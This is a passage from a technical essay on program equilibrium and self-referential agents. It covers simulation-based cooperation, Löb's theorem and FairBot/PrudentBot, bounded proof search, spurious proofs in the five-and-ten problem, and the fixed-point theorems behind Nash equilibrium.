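This rises with q and reaches 2 when q = 1, so no other program would get player 2 more than the 2 it already gets.

Extra spaces and rearranged conditions no longer matter, because the program runs its opponent's code instead of comparing texts. The two players can choose different values of ε and still cooperate.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The random draw corresponds to the first round. He turns other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, provided they respond only to the opponent's last move, and shows that the programs inherit properties of the strategies. For example, tit for tat loses a little to a constant defector in the first round, and the program loses ε to the same opponent.

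Like tit for tat, the program also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, called this "pretty sad". Oesterheld replied that the opponent's designer may have drawn it at random from a long list of programs, in which the bottom one always cooperates and each of the others cooperates only with players who cooperate with the one below it. A player who defects against the bottom program gains 1 but loses 2 against the program above it, which then defects. If the two programs are about equally likely, defecting is a mistake. Defecting would be right against a program whose author didn't understand the game, and Oesterheld said on AXRP that in an actual tournament he would mostly try to exploit such programs.

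Filan also objected that two of these programs waste time by simulating each other until a random draw ends the chain. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the chain's length directly, and skip the simulations.

### Which equilibria simulation can reach

Cooper and colleagues asked whether programs that run their opponents without reading the opponents' source code can reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. Oesterheld's original program falls well short of this because it can run only one simulation per call.

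Suppose there are three players and each program, unless its draw stops it, simulates both of the others. The expected number of simulations is 2(1 − ε) at the first level and 4(1 − ε)² at the second, and it nearly doubles at each level when ε = 0.05. Let h be the probability that the whole process halts. Either the draw stops it at once or both simulations have to halt, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². This equation has two fixed points, h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). The smaller one is the halting probability. If we start with h = 0, the probability of having halted before any draw, and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, each step allows one more level of simulation, and the values climb towards the smaller fixed point without passing it. For ε = 0.05, the programs halt with probability 1/19, or about 5%.

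To fix this, Cooper and colleagues give each program a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. The program computes T, the count of numbers that come before the first one below ε. For example, if ε is 0.05 and the sequence is 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, then T is 3. If T is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, on the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. Every simulation then starts with a smaller T, just as every call of the factorial program starts with a smaller n, so all the simulations end, however many there are.

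The programs can now base their moves on a whole simulated history of play. For example, they can cooperate until somebody defects and punish from then on. But if at least two players use an ε below 1/2, the number of simulations grows so fast with T that the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so programs that store and reuse the results have a finite expected running time.

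If all the players receive the same random sequence, such programs can reach any payoffs that give every player more than the minimax, including some that require the players to coordinate their random choices. The players have to agree beforehand to use the same source of randomness and the same ε, and their programs have to punish players who make private random choices. Oesterheld described these requirements as a drawback that his original program does not have. If the players use different values of ε, the programs still halt, but the proof about payoffs no longer applies.

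Without shared randomness, the players' simulations no longer agree. But in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind can still reach any payoffs that independent strategies can produce, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff.

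Other games need a different sort of simulation. In one example, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair and return $4. Suppose player 2's program is always fair, and player 1's program runs it once and sends the money if the result is fair. This is not an equilibrium, because player 2 could switch to a program that is greedy a quarter of the time. Player 1 would then send the money with probability 3/4, and player 2 would get an average of 0.75 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6) = $2.25 instead of $2. If player 1's program instead runs player 2's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both results are fair, the same switch gets player 2 an average of about $1.69. No other probability of being greedy gets player 2 more than $2 on average, so the two programs are now an equilibrium.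 Both programs halt because player 2's program doesn't run any simulations.

Without shared randomness, no simulating program can reach certain outcomes. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. Any pirate can hire a lawyer, but a single lawyer cannot stop a defector. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. So to stop a defector, the other two have to hire lawyers at the same time.

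Suppose that simulating programs could keep all three pirates cooperating. A program's depth is the number of nested levels of simulation it runs, which varies with its random numbers. Let t be the largest number such that pirate 1's depth is at least t with probability 3/4 or more, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever its depth is t or greater. To notice this, pirate 2's program has to simulate pirate 1 at depth t, so its own depth must be at least t + 1. Let r be the probability that it is. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, pirate 1 gains 4 with probability at least 3/4 × (1 − r) and loses 1 with probability r, so defecting is unprofitable on average only if r is at least 3/4. (Punishing pirate 1 by defecting does not work, because pirate 1 would still get 14 at least three quarters of the time, which averages more than 10.) But pirate 2 could then defect at depth t + 1 or greater,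 and by the same calculation pirate 1's depth would have to be at least t + 2 with probability 3/4 or more. This contradicts the choice of t as the largest such number.

The proof assumes that programs cannot punish a defector by refusing to halt. Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can keep the pirates cooperating because each program is certain to detect the changed text. Cooper and colleagues left open exactly which equilibria can be reached by programs that simulate each other without shared randomness, and in 2026 Oesterheld thought the question was still open even for two players.

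## Agents that act on proofs about themselves: the diagonal lemma and Löb's theorem

A program can predict its opponent without running it by searching for a proof of what the opponent will do. FairBot does this in Peano arithmetic (PA). FairBot's definition refers to FairBot itself, so we need a proof that a program fitting the definition exists. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that such self-referential programs exist, and the diagonal lemma shows the same for self-referential sentences of arithmetic.

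### The diagonal lemma

Arithmetic is only about numbers, so logicians give every formula a code number. Write ⌜φ⌝ for the code number of φ. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula φ(y) with one free variable y, there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves

ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝).

In other words, ψ is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code number has the property φ. The proof builds ψ:

1. Let d be the function that takes the code number n of a formula α(y) and returns the code number of α(n), the sentence that results from putting n in place of y.
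2. This function is computable, so some formula D(n, m) of arithmetic expresses "d(n) = m", and for each particular n, PA proves which m is the right one.
3. Let β(y) be the formula "d(y) has the property φ", or in symbols ∃m (D(y, m) ∧ φ(m)), and let b be its code number.
4. Let ψ be the sentence β(b). It is the claim that d(b) has the property φ.
5. By step 1, d(b) is the code number of β(b), which is ψ. PA can carry out this calculation, so it proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝).

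Putting β's own code number into β is the same move as s(p, p) in Kleene's proof.

To apply the lemma to agents, Barasz and colleagues represent an agent as a formula X(y). The agent X cooperates with Y if the sentence X(⌜Y⌝) is true, and defects if it is false. FairBot must be a formula FB(y) that is equivalent to "PA proves the sentence obtained by putting ⌜FB⌝ into the formula with code number y". Such a formula exists because the proof above still works if φ has an extra variable that stays free throughout. The rule "cooperate if it is provable that my opponent cooperates with me" therefore has a definite meaning against every opponent, even when nobody can work out whether FairBot cooperates.

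*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes two notations that are easy to confuse. People use "PA proves A" to make a claim about PA from outside, while □A is a sentence of arithmetic that expresses the same claim through code numbers, so PA can use □A in its own proofs.

### Löb's theorem, step by step

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □C → C, then PA proves C. The derivation needs three facts about provability:

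- (a) If PA proves A, then PA proves □A, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that PA can carry out.
- (b) PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of A → B and a proof of A combine into a proof of B.
- (c) PA proves □A → □□A, which is fact (a) established inside PA.

Suppose that PA proves □C → C. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence Ψ such that PA proves Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C). PA then proves each of the following:

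1. Ψ → (□Ψ → C), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(Ψ → (□Ψ → C)), from line 1 by (a).
3. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □C), from line 2 by using (b) twice.
4. □Ψ → □□Ψ, by (c).
5. □Ψ → □C, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □Ψ → C, from line 5 and the assumption □C → C.
7. Ψ, from line 6 and the other half of the equivalence.
8. □Ψ, from line 7 by (a).
9. C, from lines 6 and 8.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □C → C ("if PA proves C, then C is true") only for sentences C that it also proves. This is so even though anyone who trusts PA believes □C → C for every C. If C is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □C → C amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

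### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each, so PA also proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B, so both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev.

The argument does not require the programs to be copies, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can also use different proof systems, as long as both extend a common system that supports Löb's theorem and can prove that they extend it. For example, one FairBot could use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They would still cooperate, even though their proof systems contradict each other.

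Critch and colleagues find the proof hard to relate to the agents, because Ψ is an abstract sentence that neither designer wrote. They conjecture that a more direct argument exists, in which the whole proof refers to itself: "this proof is a proof of C, so C is provable, so C".

### Equations with the unknown inside a box

Provability logic, or GL, keeps only the part of arithmetic that these arguments use. Its formulas contain sentence letters, "and", "or", "not", "if" and □. Its axioms are the tautologies, fact (b), and Löb's theorem in the form □(□A → A) → □A. Its rules allow one to infer B from A and A → B, and □A from A. Fact (c) follows from these axioms and rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, so it does not need to be an axiom. Anything GL proves remains provable in PA when sentences of arithmetic replace the letters.

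Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the modal fixed-point theorem in 1975. If every occurrence of p in φ(p) lies inside a □, then there is a formula H without p such that GL proves H ↔ φ(H). The diagonal lemma already gives a solution in arithmetic. The theorem adds that the solution can be written without self-reference and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes the theorem as an explicit procedure for finding H.

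Löb's theorem gives a short proof of uniqueness. Suppose that p ↔ φ(p) and q ↔ φ(q) are both provable. If PA proves p ↔ q, then replacing p with q inside a box doesn't change the boxed formula's truth value. The unknown occurs only inside boxes in φ, so φ(p) and φ(q) have the same truth value, and so do p and q. This reasoning works inside PA, so PA proves □(p ↔ q) → (p ↔ q). By Löb's theorem, PA proves p ↔ q.

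If the right-hand side is a single boxed formula □C(p), the solution is □C(⊤), where ⊤ is a trivially true sentence. Let ⊥ be the negation of ⊤, so □⊥ is the claim that PA is inconsistent. Let p be "the agent acts".

The solution to p ↔ □p is □⊤, which is a theorem. So if an agent acts whenever it can prove that it acts, then it does act, and PA proves this.

Suppose an agent acts if and only if PA proves that it won't act. If p means "the agent acts" and □ means "PA proves", then p ↔ □¬p. The solution is □¬⊤, or □⊥, which says that PA is inconsistent. Assuming that PA is consistent, the agent therefore does nothing. But PA cannot prove that the agent does nothing, because doing so would prove PA's own consistency.

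A substitution reduces the equation p ↔ ¬□p to one whose right side is a single boxed formula. If q is □p, then p is equivalent to ¬q, so q ↔ □¬q. The solution is that q is equivalent to □⊥, which makes p equivalent to ¬□⊥. This p is Gödel's sentence, which is true but not provable in PA. So an agent that acts unless it can prove in PA that it acts does act, but PA can't prove that it does.

The theorem fails without the box. Every sentence solves p ↔ p, and no sentence solves p ↔ ¬p unless PA is inconsistent. This is consistent with the diagonal lemma, which covers only properties of code numbers that a formula can express. A formula can express "the sentence with code number y is provable", but no formula can express "the sentence with code number y is false". If one could, the lemma would produce a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own falsehood. Alfred Tarski used this argument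 to show that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

### Reading off outcomes level by level

For agents that act only on provability, a simple calculation replaces the proofs. It evaluates every formula at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. At level 0, every formula of the form □A is true.
2. At any later level, □A is true if A is true at every lower level, and false otherwise.
3. "And", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual within each level.

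If the unknowns occur only inside boxes, their values at each level depend only on lower levels, so the calculation is never circular. Once □A is false it stays false, so each boxed formula changes value at most once and the calculation ends. When every boxed formula has the same value at two successive levels, nothing changes at later levels. The final value gives the agent's action.

The early levels represent situations that PA cannot rule out. At level 0, PA proves everything, including 0 = 1. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. PA proves a formula of this kind exactly when it is true at every level. Let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and PA+2 be PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 proves the formulas true from level 1 on, and PA+2 proves those true from level 2 on.

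| Equation | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | true |
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | true |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | false |
| p ↔ □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |

Barasz and colleagues used a computer program to check their results, which cover four agents in particular. CooperateBot always cooperates, DefectBot always defects, and FairBot is defined above. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could get more by defecting. PrudentBot is meant to correct this. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

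Each entry gives the action of the agent in the row, then that of the agent in the column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

The last row of the table of levels gives PrudentBot's equation against CooperateBot. PrudentBot cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects from level 2 on. It therefore actually defects, but PA+2 is the weakest of these systems that can prove this.

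PrudentBot needs PA+1 because its opponent's defection against DefectBot may depend on failing to find a proof. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if □⊥ is true, which holds only at level 0. PA therefore cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, two copies of it would cooperate only at level 0, so they would in fact defect against each other.

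It also needs to check how its opponent treats some third agent. Suppose an agent acts only on provable facts about how its opponent plays against it, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot finds a proof of this and cooperates in return, just as PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. The agent therefore has to treat the two alike.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot by comparing it to a cold virus. The virus could have mutated and put its host in hospital but didn't, so in a sense it "cooperated", yet nobody thinks the host should repay it by infecting friends. Still, PrudentBot is not the best agent against every opponent. For any two agents of this kind that behave differently, a third agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

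### Agents with a finite proof budget

A FairBot that has to halt needs a limit on proof length. DupocBot(k) ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and CupodBot(k) ("cooperate unless proof of defection") search only proofs of at most k characters.

Such a program can fail to prove obvious facts if its budget is small. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no 10-character text proves that DefectBot defects. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

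Ordinary Löb's theorem does not show that two copies of DupocBot cooperate, because the proof it provides might be longer than k. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, proved a version that keeps track of length. Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k characters". Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that eventually stays above some constant multiple of log k. Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k above some k₁,

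□_f(k) p[k] → p[k].

Then, if the system meets some conditions on how efficiently it can write and check proofs, it proves p[k] for every k above some number k₂.

Applied to DupocBot, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let p[k] be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself".
2. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and DupocBot(k) cooperates. So □ₖp[k] → p[k], and one general argument proves this for all k together.
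3. By Critch's theorem with f(k) = k, the system has a single proof that p[k] is true for every k above k₂.
4. That proof has some fixed length N. To apply it to one particular k, one has to write out k, which takes a number of characters proportional to log k.
5. N plus a multiple of log k is less than k once k is large enough, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

The theorem shows that such a threshold exists but does not give its value. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for a particular proof system and coding of sentences as an open problem. A related question is how long the proof of C has to be, given a proof of □C → C with k symbols. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

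DupocBot also cooperates with programs quite unlike itself. According to Critch and colleagues' account of Critch's work, it does so, roughly, if the opponent always cooperates with agents whose cooperation is easy to verify. DupocBot defects against an opponent that would cooperate but whose code is too complicated to analyse within its budget.

The agents can also choose randomly. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, where q is at least 1/2. Critch and colleagues show that, with a large enough budget, two copies of this agent both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.9 this is 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

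### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k) while CupodBot(k) cooperates, but they could not prove it. The conjecture would follow if the two programs were exact mirror images, with C and D exchanged. They would then take opposite actions, and because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it would have to be the one that defects. But they pointed out that exchanging the letters in the two programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker, so proofs about C might be shorter than proofs about D.

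Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by choosing a symmetric proof system. They added two constants to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, measured in symbols, so DupocBot(k) finds a proof exactly when its mirror image finds the mirrored proof. They also gave each program a name inside the system that becomes the name of the mirrored program when the constants are exchanged. This makes the symmetry argument valid, and the outcome is (D, C) for every k in this system.

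The versions with unlimited proof search reach the same outcome. Let d be "DupocBot cooperates" and c be "CupodBot cooperates". Then d ↔ □c and c ↔ ¬□¬d. At level 0, d is true and c is false. From level 1 on, d is false and c is true.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their theory in Lean, a language in which a small program verifies every step of a proof. Language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs using proofs short enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues had assumed that verifying a proof of length n takes a proof of length proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in n. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are extremely short compared with k.

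### When the outcome depends on proof length

Some outcomes depend on whether the failure of a search has a short proof. For example, a program could be written to cooperate if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, and otherwise to defect. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved something false. Assuming that the system proves only truths, the program finds no such proof and defects, so "this program defects" is true but has no proof of at most k symbols. This is the equation p ↔ □¬p with a limit on proof length. Unlike in the version without a limit, a longer proof does exist, because one can check every text of up to k symbols and find that none is a proof that the program defects.

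DupocBot faces the same difficulty against CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent's text is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot only because this search fails. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing.

Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot found its proof, this would settle an open question about consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". The system proves Con(n) for every particular n, but Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof has at least about n^ε symbols for some positive constant ε. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough, and DupocBot's proof would show that they are. So for large k, the outcome is (C, C) if the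 proof fits in the budget and (D, C) if it doesn't.

Barasz and colleagues expected all of their results to carry over to bounded programs with suitable parameters, while Critch and colleagues were less sure. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded PrudentBot that uses the same budget k for both of its tests. It still defects against CooperateBot, but against DupocBot or a copy of itself, the outcome is (C, C) if the required proofs about failed searches fit in the budget, and (D, D) if they don't. A bounded PrudentBot can't use a stronger system for its test against DefectBot, only a larger budget.

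### A program that defects against everyone

Critch and colleagues also described DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues proved that for any opponent, DIMCID defects once its budget is large enough. Critch and colleagues had stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID tries to prove the conditional ¬p → q, which is equivalent in ordinary logic to "p or q". Adding one line to a proof of p gives a proof of "p or q", and DIMCID defects if it finds that proof. So the system proves that if p is provable, then p is true, and p follows by the bounded version of Löb's theorem. This argument requires no assumption about q. The conditional is true because DIMCID doesn't cooperate, regardless of what the opponent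 would have done.

### Taking $5 when $10 is available

The same flaw appears in agents that choose actions by proving what each would yield. *Updateless decision theory*, or UDT, evaluates an agent's whole policy instead of each action separately. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a version that searches for proofs of how much utility the world contains if the agent's program selects a given policy. One reason to want such an agent is that the designer does not have to locate it in the world or list its copies, since this is left to the proof search.

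Benson-Tilsen (2014) credits Slepnev with a precise model of this idea, in which a program A chooses an action and a known, deterministic program U computes the resulting utility. A searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A = a, then U = u". The diagonal lemma or Kleene's theorem guarantees that A can refer to itself in this way, so an agent can meet this specification, though it may still choose badly.

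*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains this with the "five-and-ten problem". The agent can take $5 or $10, and its utility is the amount it takes. Suppose that it searches all proofs up to some length for a statement of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

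Now suppose that P has a proof within the search limit:

1. The agent finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so it takes the $5.
2. Since A = 5 and U = 5, the first half of P is true.
3. Since A is not 10, the second half is true as well, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
4. So if P has a proof within the limit, P is true, and the proof system can verify this reasoning.
5. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, if the limit is large enough, P has a proof that the agent finds. It takes the $5.

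Such a proof is called spurious, although it contains no error and P is true. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. That conditional is true only because the agent takes the $5.

The post *Issue with the 5 10 problem* questions step 1, because "P is provable" and "the agent finds a proof of P in its search" are different claims. The objection is right for an agent that acts on the first proof it finds, since it might find the honest statement first, with x = 5 and y = 10, and take the $10. But the agent above takes the $5 if a suitable proof exists anywhere within its limit, so the order of the search doesn't matter.

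In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, cousin_it (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first raising the problem of spurious proofs and describes an agent that receives a proof from someone else. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works out the problem on its own. A malicious supplier can give the agent a proof that is valid but spurious, so checking the proof more carefully does not help.

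### Repairs and their limits

Shortening the proof search may not help. *Embedded Agency* points out that spurious proofs can be short, and that they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. Uncertainty does not remove the problem either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

A better repair, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains, is to have the agent first search for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* calls this the chicken rule. If the proof system proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, because it would then take the action and make the proof's conclusion false.

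In the five-and-ten problem, the rule prevents a spurious proof of "if A = 10, then U = 0". The system can prove "if A = 10, then U = 10" from the definition of U, so if it could also prove the spurious statement, it could prove that A is not 10. The agent would find that proof and take the $10, which would make the proof's conclusion false. When the searches are bounded, the search for proofs that the agent will not take an action has to allow slightly longer proofs than the main search, because deriving "A is not 10" adds a few lines to any spurious proof.

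A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposed choosing the action with the highest provable lower bound on utility. This has much the same effect as the chicken rule. If the system proved that the agent would not take some action, it could prove any lower bound for that action, so the action would rank at least as high as every other.

For agents that use probabilities instead of proofs, the counterpart of the chicken rule is to take each action at random with a small probability ε. The agent can then estimate what an unusual action yields from the times when earlier, simpler versions of itself took it. The agent does worse whenever the random action is bad, and the estimate is misleading if a random choice has different effects from a deliberate one.

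Even with unlimited proof search, the chicken rule does not always lead to the best action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 is better because PA is consistent, but the agent takes it only if PA proves that it yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

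In the level-by-level method, PA proves everything at level 0, so this agent takes action 1, but it gets 0 because PA is inconsistent at that level. PA therefore can't prove that action 1 yields 10, and from level 1 on the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Because the agent takes action 1 only at level 0, PA does prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The example counts against Scott Garrabrant's informal conjecture that the length of proofs can distinguish real consequences of an action from spurious ones, because the real consequence here has no proof.

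If this agent also follows the chicken rule, its choice depends on the order of its checks. Suppose it first looks for a proof that it won't take action 1, and then for a proof that it won't take action 2. At level 0 it takes action 1 and gets 0, as before. PA still cannot prove that action 1 yields 10, so the agent ends up taking action 2. If it checks action 2 first, it takes action 2 at level 0 and action 1 at level 1, where PA is consistent and action 1 yields 10. The statement "if it takes action 1, it gets 10" then holds at every level, so PA proves it, and the agent takes action 1 at every later level.

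## Agents that play equilibria: Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

Kleene's theorem and the diagonal lemma solve equations about program texts and sentences. When an agent's description refers to its own probabilities, the unknown is a number or a list of numbers, and the existence of a solution depends on continuity. The simplest such agent is a forecaster whose published forecast affects the event it predicts.

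### A forecast that changes the event

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people act on a forecast and change the outcome. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani published a formal reply about prices, *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon published one about elections. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that both replies need only one substantial assumption, continuity.

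Suppose a pollster publishes a probability p that a candidate will win, and the publication changes the true probability to r(p). The forecast is correct if r(p) = p. If r is continuous, a correct forecast exists:

1. Let g(p) = r(p) − p.
2. Since r(0) is a probability, it is at least 0, so g(0) ≥ 0.
3. Since r(1) is at most 1, g(1) ≤ 0.
4. A continuous function that starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 0 equals 0 somewhere on the way, and there r(p) = p.

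Simon made the same argument with a picture of a square, with forecasts along the bottom, outcomes up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge that stays within the square must touch the diagonal.

For example, if supporters of the weaker candidate turn out in greater numbers, r might be r(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0.9 then lowers the probability to 0.45, but a forecast of 0.6 leaves it at 0.6. A pollster who didn't know r could approach 0.6 by publishing each resulting probability as the next forecast, since every round halves the error. If r(p) = 1 − p, the same procedure starting at 0.9 alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, although 0.5 is correct. The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, even when this procedure doesn't reach it.

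Votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share cannot respond continuously to a forecast. If the response is gradual, though, some forecast will still be nearly correct. Suppose there are 1,000 voters, and raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than two votes. Unless a forecast of 1,000 votes is exactly right, there are two neighbouring forecasts where the lower is at or below its result and the higher is above its result. The result minus the forecast changes by at most three votes between them, so at least one of the two forecasts is wrong by no more than one vote.

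A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer model, an economy with uncertainty, and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

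### Brouwer's theorem

Brouwer's theorem extends the crossing argument to lists of numbers. Let K be a non-empty, compact, convex set in a finite-dimensional space. Then every continuous function F from K to itself has a fixed point. In such a space, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary points. It is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

The theorem fails without these conditions. On the unbounded real line, F(x) = x + 1 has no fixed point. On the numbers greater than 0 and up to 1, F(x) = x/2 has none, because x/2 = x only at the boundary point 0, which the set excludes. A circle without its interior is not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point on it.

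Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, derive Brouwer's theorem from a fact about labelled triangles, Sperner's lemma. In two dimensions, let K be a triangle whose points are the lists x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) of probabilities that sum to 1. The proof goes as follows:

1. Divide K into small triangles. Label each of their corners v with a number i such that vᵢ > 0 and F(v)ᵢ ≤ vᵢ. Such an i exists, because otherwise the probabilities in F(v) would sum to more than 1.
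2. The three corners of K get the labels 1, 2 and 3, and points on a side of K get only the labels of that side's ends.
3. Some small triangle has all three labels. To see this, treat each small edge with the labels 1 and 2 as a door. Doors to the outside lie only on the side of K between corners 1 and 2, and there is an odd number of them, because the label changes an odd number of times along that side. A small triangle has one door if it has all three labels, and otherwise none or two. Someone who enters from outside and keeps going through new doors therefore ends in a fully labelled triangle or goes back outside. Walks that go back outside use up the outer doors in pairs, so at least one walk ends inside.
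4. Repeat this with smaller and smaller triangles. Because K is compact, some sequence of fully labelled triangles shrinks to a point x. Because F is continuous, F(x)ᵢ ≤ xᵢ for every i. Both lists sum to 1, so F(x) = x.

### Best replies and Kakutani's theorem

A player's best reply usually does not vary continuously with the other players' strategies. In Matching Pennies, player 1's best reply jumps from tails to heads as player 2's probability of heads passes 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 every mixed strategy is a best reply. Brouwer's theorem therefore does not apply.

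Kakutani's theorem, from 1941, lets F return the whole set of best replies. Let K be as in Brouwer's theorem, and let F assign a subset F(x) of K to each x in K. There is an x that belongs to F(x) if:

1. F(x) is non-empty for every x;
2. F(x) is convex for every x; and
3. F has a closed graph, which means that if xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y, and each yₙ belongs to F(xₙ), then y belongs to F(x).

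Kakutani's theorem follows from Brouwer's by approximation. We lay a fine triangular grid over K, pick one point of F(v) at each grid corner v, and fill in the values between corners by weighted averages. This gives a continuous function, so it has a fixed point xₙ, which is a weighted average of points picked at nearby corners. As we make the grid finer, we can take a sequence along which the fixed points, the picked points and the weights all converge. Let x be the limit of the xₙ. Because F has a closed graph, the picked points converge to points of F(x). Since x is a weighted average of these limits and F(x) is convex, x belongs to F(x).

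*Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A profile gives a mixed strategy for every player. Let K be the set of all profiles, and for each x in K, let F(x) be the set of profiles in which each player's strategy is a best reply to x.

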